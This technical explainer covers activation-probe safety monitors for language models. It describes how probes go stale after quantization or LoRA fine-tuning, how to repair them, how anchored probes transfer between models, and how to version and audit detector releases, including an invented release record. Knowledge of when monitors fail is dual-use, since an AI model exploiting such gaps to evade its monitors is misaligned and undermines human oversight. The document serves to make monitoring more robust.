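An unchanged detector can become less accurate when its base model changes, a loss called staleness. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured staleness by training linear probes on two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, and testing the same probes after twelve kinds of update to the models.

Five of the updates quantized the model. Three used LoRA to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for following instructions, refusing unsafe requests, or removing personal data from text. Three more merged these adapters into the main weights. The last, QLoRA, trained a refusal adapter on a model already quantized to 4 bits.

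Duan trained the probes to detect harmful requests, high-stakes requests, personal data, or unsafe prompts among harmless lookalikes from XSTest. Each probe read the last prompt token at one of six layers, and each combination had five probes trained on different subsamples. Three quantization methods were available only for Qwen, so there were 2,520 comparisons of AUROC before and after an update.

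| Update | Comparisons | Median change in AUROC | Fell by 0.05 or more | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, bitsandbytes library | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization, weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization, weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA adapter, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
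| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Merging an adapter made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the new weights and not from the way the server applies them.

The rates are less precise than they would be with 2,520 independent comparisons, because the main experiment has only eight trained adapters, four per model, and the five probes in each group share most of their training data. Duan's 95% interval for LoRA, 39.8 to 47.0%, treats every comparison as independent and is therefore too narrow. The gap between quantization and fine-tuning is large enough that it would probably remain in a calculation that accounted for this dependence.

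Probes for personal data degraded most often. Their AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of comparisons, against 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes requests and 8% for the XSTest prompts. These shares include quantization, which caused only 16 drops that large in the whole study, so at least 344 of the 420 comparisons for personal-data probes after fine-tuning (82%) must have shown such a drop. The adapter that removes personal data can't be the main reason, because it and its merged copy account for only 120 of the 420 comparisons.

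AUROC also understates the loss at low false-positive rates (FPRs). For high-stakes probes, the median AUROC fell by 0.014, but the share of cases caught at an FPR of 1% fell by 11.7 percentage points. The second figure is noisy because each test set had at most about 150 harmless prompts, so an FPR of 1% allows only one false alarm. A user who keeps the old threshold may also see more false alarms, as in the update that Shire and Kim studied.

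The XSTest probes look safe in Duan's results, but *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* reports a later test in which ordinary XSTest probes on Qwen2.5 3B and 7B lost 0.05 to 0.10 AUROC after fine-tuning on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. The fine-tuning data differed from Duan's, and the AUROC figures are averages over layers, so one bad layer can lower them. Still, a probe that remains accurate after one adapter needs to be tested again when another is applied.

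The later study also gives little support to Duan's finding that QLoRA is the most damaging update. Duan's LoRA results are averaged over three adapters, while the QLoRA results come from a refusal adapter alone. When the later study trained both kinds of adapter on the same refusal data, LoRA did more damage in two of four comparisons and QLoRA did more in the other two. Like Duan, the later study found that quantization alone is milder, although 4-bit quantization lowered the performance of the 3B model's probes by 3.6 points, mostly at one layer.

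### Repairing a stale probe

Retraining a probe on the updated model's activations usually restores its performance. In 42 cases that Duan checked, retraining recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. At that rate, a probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.85 would return to about 0.948. The updated model's activations therefore still contain the information, but the probe's old weights no longer extract it correctly.

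In an extreme toy example, an update rotates every activation by 90 degrees, so a request whose activation was (3, 4) now has (−4, 3). A probe with weights (1, 0) scores the request 3 before the update and −4 after it. Rotating the activation back before scoring would restore the original score without any labels.

Duan's label-free repair does this with real activations. It runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the unchanged probe to the mapped activations. In 216 test cases, 111 probes were stale enough to need repair, and the method repaired all of them. The criterion was lenient, because a probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.65 would count as repaired at 0.71. The actual results were much better, with personal-data probes, for example, returning to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855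 originally.

This repair needs activations from the old model, so developers should keep a copy of a base model before replacing it, or at least save its activations on a set of unlabelled prompts. The map becomes part of the detector, and it works only for one model, update and layer. Even if the repair restores the AUROC, the old threshold may need to change.

Duan also trained a predictor that ranks probes by their risk of a large drop, using only information available before the update. When a team could retest only 30% of the combinations, the ranking found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler methods. On a base model absent from its training data, the predictor was barely better than a lookup table of past averages. A company with five probes should test all five after every update, but the ranking is more useful to one with dozens of probes and hundreds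 of customer adapters.

### Probes built to move between models

The relative-representations study tries to avoid the problem by changing the probe's input. The developers choose a fixed list of example texts, called anchors, and describe each request by the angles between its activation and those of the anchors. In the toy example, if the anchors' activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the request's angles to them are 0.93 and 0.64 radians. If all the model's activations rotate by a quarter circle, these angles stay the same because the anchors' activations rotate with the request's.

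With 300 anchors, a request also becomes 300 angles for every model, whatever the size of the activations. The study's main version joins the activations from all layers before measuring the angles, so nobody has to match layers between models. A team can move a probe to a new model by running the anchors through that model once, and needs no labels from it.

The table gives AUROC for ordinary probes, for anchored probes used on the model they were trained on, and for anchored probes moved from another model. For the last column, the researchers chose the source probe that worked best on the other models in the pool. In the first two rows, the probe predicts whether Llama Guard 3 would classify the model's answer as unsafe. In the third row, it predicts whether a half-finished solution to a maths problem will be correct when finished.

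| Test | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe, moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails prompts | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Toxic-chat prompts | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| MATH-500 problems | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

According to the paper's summary, moved probes keep at least 85% of their above-chance AUROC, averaged within each type of task. On BeaverTails alone, they keep (0.864 − 0.5)/(0.949 − 0.5), or 81%.

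Moving a probe to an unfamiliar model family was riskier. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the BeaverTails probe had an AUROC of 0.575 and the Toxic-chat probe 0.669. The BeaverTails figure is very uncertain because the newer models gave unsafe answers to only 1 to 5% of prompts. The result for maths is clearer. A moved probe scored 0.524, close to guessing, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS itself scored 0.787, so the model contained relevant information that the moved probe did not detect.

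In a related test on BeaverTails, the loss was again larger at a fixed false-positive rate than in AUROC. Moving the probe lowered AUROC from 0.941 to 0.840 and the share of cases caught at a 10% false-positive rate from 82% to 61%.

The results are more encouraging for updates to the same model. After refusal fine-tuning, ordinary probes on Qwen2.5 7B lost 4.8 to 8.1 points of AUROC and anchored probes lost 0.1 to 1.2. On the 3B model, ordinary probes lost 8.0 to 9.8 points and anchored probes lost 3.3 to 4.2. But these anchored probes read six layers together, while each ordinary probe read one. Anchored probes that read one layer did worse than ordinary ones in all four updates of the 7B model, so much of the benefit may come from combining layers. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary probe on the same six layers, which would settle this.

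A release of an anchored probe has to contain the anchor texts in order, their original activations and the angle formula. Using cosine similarity instead of the angle raised the losses on the 3B model from about 3–4 points to about 6–8. After an update to the same model, users should generally keep the original anchor activations. Recomputing them with the updated 3B model increased the loss from 3.6 to 6.5 points in one case and never reduced it by more than a point. A different model needs new anchor activations, because its vectors have different lengths and meanings.

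### What each change requires

No numbering scheme for detectors is established yet. The following proposal borrows the three-part numbers common in software, such as 2.1.0, and bases them on what a user would notice:

- The first number changes if the same request can get a different score, beyond the stated tolerance.
- The second changes if scores stay the same but the verdict or the action can change.
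- The third changes if only the knowledge about the detector, or the list of supported configurations, has changed.

| Change | Probe | Threshold | Tests | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New base checkpoint | Retrain or realign | Set again | All | First |
| New or changed adapter | Test, then realign or retrain if stale | Set again | All | First |
| Adapter merged into the weights | Keep if reference scores match | Keep if they match | Reference inputs and a short benchmark run | Third if scores match, otherwise first |
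| Precision or quantization | Keep unless the tests show a loss | Check on fresh harmless cases | Reference inputs and benchmark | Third if scores match, otherwise first |
| Layer | Retrain | Set again | All | First |
| Training data | Retrain | Set again | All | First |
| Threshold, its budget or calibration data | Keep | Set again | FPR and TPR from stored scores | Second |
| Benchmark | Keep | Keep | The new benchmark | Third |

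Under this rule, Gao's new treatment of scores equal to the threshold would change the second number, because it could alter a verdict on new data.

The rule is manageable even for a company that serves 200 customer adapters on one base model, though each adapter needs its own threshold. A false-alarm budget of 5% requires at least 59 harmless requests per adapter, or 11,800 in total, and the company only needs to check that these are harmless. It can reuse the same harmful test texts for every adapter, because only the activations change. A script can do all of this and write one record per adapter.

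### An illustrative release record

The record below describes an invented probe, and its names, hashes and results are made up. The dots stand for the rest of each hash.

```yaml
# ILLUSTRATIVE: this probe, its files and its numbers are invented
detector: cyber-request-probe
version: 2.0.0        # replaces 1.4.0, retrained on more data
target: requests for working help with a cyberattack (definition 3)

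data:
  split_by: hash of request ID
  train:       {sha256: 4be1..., harmful: 2000, harmless: 6000}
  calibration: {sha256: 91c7..., harmless: 100}
  test:        {sha256: d05a..., harmful: 200, harmless: 500}

base_model:
  repository: example-org/example-8b-instruct
  revision: 7f3c...
  adapter: none
  precision: bfloat16
  template_sha256: c2d8...
  system_prompt: none

capture:
  point: output of model.layers.15, counted from 0
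  tokens: user's turn, without template markers
  max_length: 4096, cut at the start
  layer_choice: sweep.csv, 5-fold cross-validation on train

probe:
  algorithm: logistic regression, C = 0.01, seed 0
  weights: {file: probe.safetensors, sha256: a96e...}
  scaling: means and standard deviations in weights file, not folded in
  pooling: mean of raw token scores
  software: {file: environment.lock, sha256: 70dd...}

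threshold:
  value: 1.12
  alarm: score above value
  unit: one request
  rule: 2nd-highest of 100 harmless calibration scores
  budget: 5% false alarms, 95% confidence
  action: send to guard model

benchmark:
  false_alarms: 12 of 500 (2.4%, 95% interval 1.4-4.1%)
  caught: 150 of 200 (75.0%, 95% interval 68.6-80.5%)
  word_count_classifier: caught 96 of 200, 12 of 500 false alarms
  auroc: 0.951
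  scores: {file: scores.csv, sha256: 38fb...}

failures:
  - Russian requests, caught 22 of 50, open
  - harmful text cut from requests over 4096 tokens, never tested
  - base model with any adapter, never tested

reference_inputs:     # raw scores, tolerance 0.05
  - {id: A, text: short attack request, score: 2.31, alarm: true}
  - {id: B, text: short harmless question, score: -1.84, alarm: false}
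  - {id: C, text: harmless 5000-token document, score: 0.42, alarm: false}
```

A full record would also store the reference texts, their token numbers and some of their activations. The scores file contains one row for each calibration and test request.

### An audit that finds a fault

Suppose an outside auditor receives this record and all the files. The auditor starts with the cheapest checks.

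1. **Files.** The auditor recalculates every hash and compares it with the record. All of them match.
2. **Data.** No request ID appears in more than one split. The auditor also reads a random sample of labels against definition 3 and finds no clear mistakes.
3. **Installation.** The auditor loads the listed revision of the base model and runs the reference inputs. The scores are 2.33, −1.83 and 0.40, all within the tolerance, and the three verdicts match.
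4. **Benchmark.** From the stored test scores, the auditor gets the published AUROC of 0.951. But at the threshold of 1.12, there are 31 false alarms and 163 caught attacks, not 12 and 150. This check fails.
5. **Threshold.** The auditor sorts the 100 calibration scores. The second-highest is 1.37, not 1.12. At 1.37, the test scores give exactly 12 false alarms and 150 caught attacks.

The benchmark results therefore describe an unreleased detector with a threshold of 1.37. According to the old record, version 1.4.0 also had a threshold of 1.12. The developers retrained the probe, calculated a new threshold and used it for the benchmark, but left the old number in the release.

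The mistake would matter to users. Six of the 100 harmless calibration scores are above 1.12, so the true false positive rate could be as high as 11.5% at 95% confidence, more than twice the budget. The measured rate on the test data is 6.2%.

The reference inputs missed the fault because none of them scores between 1.12 and 1.37. An input with an expected score of 1.30, slightly below the threshold, would have raised an unexpected alarm in step 3. Every set of reference inputs should include one case just above the threshold and one just below, both further from it than the tolerance.

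The corrected release is version 2.1.0 because the scores stay the same but the verdicts change. The developers should mark 2.0.0 as withdrawn and give the reason, but keep its record intact so that a company that stored alarms under 2.0.0 can find out which threshold produced them. The auditor can then do the most demanding check: retraining the probe from the training data and comparing its scores with the published ones.

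### File formats, signatures and inventories

The hashes in the record are useful only if users can open the files safely. Python programs often save trained models with pickle, and loading a pickle file can run any code hidden in it, so it is risky to load a detector this way from an unknown publisher. The safetensors format avoids this risk because it stores only named arrays of numbers with their shapes and number formats. A linear probe consists entirely of such arrays, so the format can store all of it. The format doesn't store the calculation that uses the arrays, so the record has to specify the scaling and pooling.

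Scikit-learn also doesn't support loading a model saved by a different version of the library. Doing so can produce an error or, worse, different results. Developers who publish the saved object anyway have to list the exact versions of Python, scikit-learn and its dependencies. For logistic regression, it is simpler to copy the weights, bias and scaling constants into a safetensors file.

A hash shows that a file matches the record, but an attacker who can replace the file on a website can usually replace the hash too. A digital signature makes such changes detectable. The developers sign the record with a private key, and anyone with the public key can verify that the record has not changed since. Because the record contains the hashes of the other files, one signature protects the whole release. A signature does not measure quality, so the faulty version 2.0.0 could have carried a valid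 one.

Existing formats can hold parts of the record. Croissant, a metadata format for machine-learning datasets from the industry group MLCommons, describes a dataset's files, hashes, licence and fields in machine-readable form. It would suit the data section, and the written definition of "harmful" could go in as an ordinary description. An AI bill of materials lists the models, datasets and software that a system depends on, so a company that keeps one can quickly find every detector that depends on a faulty base model. CycloneDX and SPDX, two standards for software inventories, both cover AI components, but neither was designed for probes, so the capture point and pooling rule would probably need custom fields.

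### Software that enforces the record

A script could easily catch the mistake in version 2.0.0, which a person filling in a form could easily make. Gao built a program of this kind, called a claim compiler, which takes the eight-field contract and the stored evidence and returns the strongest claim the evidence supports.

The compiler checks the requirements for Gao's three levels of claim in order and stops at the first one that is not met. It can also return two lower results. The result is "invalid" if the contract is incomplete or the check for cases shared between splits fails. If there is no ranking result on held-out data, the developers may claim only that they have a contract. The second level also requires the gain over the text comparator to reach a minimum set in advance.

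The compiler can't train a probe, search for a threshold or select a favourable subset, so nobody can use it to improve a result. Gao tested it with 20 invented cases that it should handle correctly, including tied scores, wrong ranks, and a false-positive rate of zero from a detector with no threshold. The compiler can't check whether its evidence is genuine, so Gao pairs it with the replay of stored scores. Developers could run both before every release. For the invented probe, such a script would have compared 1.12 with the second-highest calibration score and blocked publication.

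Checks can continue after installation. Dang, Heiniger-Schell and Lupascu (2026), in *PAC Studio Machine Learning*, describe a physics program that does this while analysing gamma-ray measurements of the electric and magnetic fields inside materials. Its models are trained on simulated spectra. The program automatically writes the training ranges into each model's card and compares them with what the user is doing. If the simulated spectra covered 20 to 180 MHz, for example, it can warn a user who asks about 250 MHz. When an older model's card is incomplete, the program fills in what it can and marks the card as unverified, which is more honest than letting users assume that someone has checked it.

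Dang and colleagues don't test whether users heed the warnings, and the paper still has placeholders for the public repository and the licence. The design would still suit detectors. A detector should refuse to start if the base model's hash or the adapter differs from the record, since its scores may then be meaningless. If a request is in an untested language, it is more sensible to log a warning and still score the request, because otherwise it would go unmonitored.

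If scikit-learn is missing, the physics program falls back on a simpler algorithm that compares the spectrum with its nearest neighbours in the training data. Two users with the same version of the program could therefore get different predictions, which would be dangerous in a detector. A detector should instead stop with an error when a required library is missing.

### Sharing rules instead of probes

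In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) propose sharing detection rules that don't depend on any one model. They define 23 "cognitive elements", such as making a threat, building trust or discussing taxes, and collect short example texts for each. Rules combine these elements. For example, the rule for tax scams raises an alarm if a conversation contains both a threat and a discussion of taxes.

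The rules and example texts are only text, so they can move between models, but each model needs its own detector. The model's owner runs the examples through it, collects the activations and trains a small neural network to recognise the elements. The team did this for four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and found noisier activations in the smaller or weaker ones.

A release of this kind has three parts that can change separately: the rules, the example texts and the trained network. Changing a rule alters verdicts but not the elements' scores, so it would change the second number in the proposed scheme. New example texts require retraining, so they would change the first number.

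Readable rules are easier to audit than weights. The rule for election propaganda raises an alarm whenever the model creates content about electoral politics, so a reader can see that it would also flag a neutral guide for voters. But readable rules can still contain mistakes. The paper gives its phishing rule both in words and as a formula. The words include "grant", but the formula uses the element for "provide/give", which is a separate item in the paper's list. A shared rule needs a single authoritative form, with a version number and a hash.

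A shared rule also has no fixed false-positive rate. On Mistral 7B, the rules raised almost no false alarms on harmless conversations written to resemble misuse, but they flagged 8.8% and 0.8% of the conversations in two more natural collections. Anyone who adopts the rules has to calibrate them on their own model and traffic.

### What a small team can do first

Most entries in a complete record take little effort if the training script writes them, because it already has the model's revision, the layer, the seed and the scaling constants in memory. Copying them by hand later takes longer and introduces errors. A complete record still takes time, and a team of two may reasonably question whether it is worthwhile for a probe that they will replace in three months.

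Storage space rarely prevents a complete release. The scores for a few hundred test requests fit in a small text file. Activations can be much larger. For 8,000 training texts of 500 tokens each, the activations from a layer with 4,096 numbers per token take about 33 GB in a 16-bit format. A linear probe with mean pooling needs only the average activation of each text, which reduces this to about 66 MB.

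The team should start with whatever it can't recreate later:

1. Save the exact base-model revision, template and settings, and keep a copy of the model if the licence allows it.
2. Store the calibration and test scores with their labels and request IDs.
3. Write down each layer, pooling rule and threshold when trying it, including the ones that fail.
4. Save about ten reference inputs with their scores, some of them close to the threshold.
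5. Keep the activations of a few hundred unlabelled prompts, in case the base model changes.

A model card, Croissant metadata and a bill of materials can wait, because the team can write them from these files at any time. Signatures become important once strangers download the detector. A team with only one afternoon should spend it on the first two items, because a provider may delete an old model revision without warning, and nobody could then produce the missing scores.
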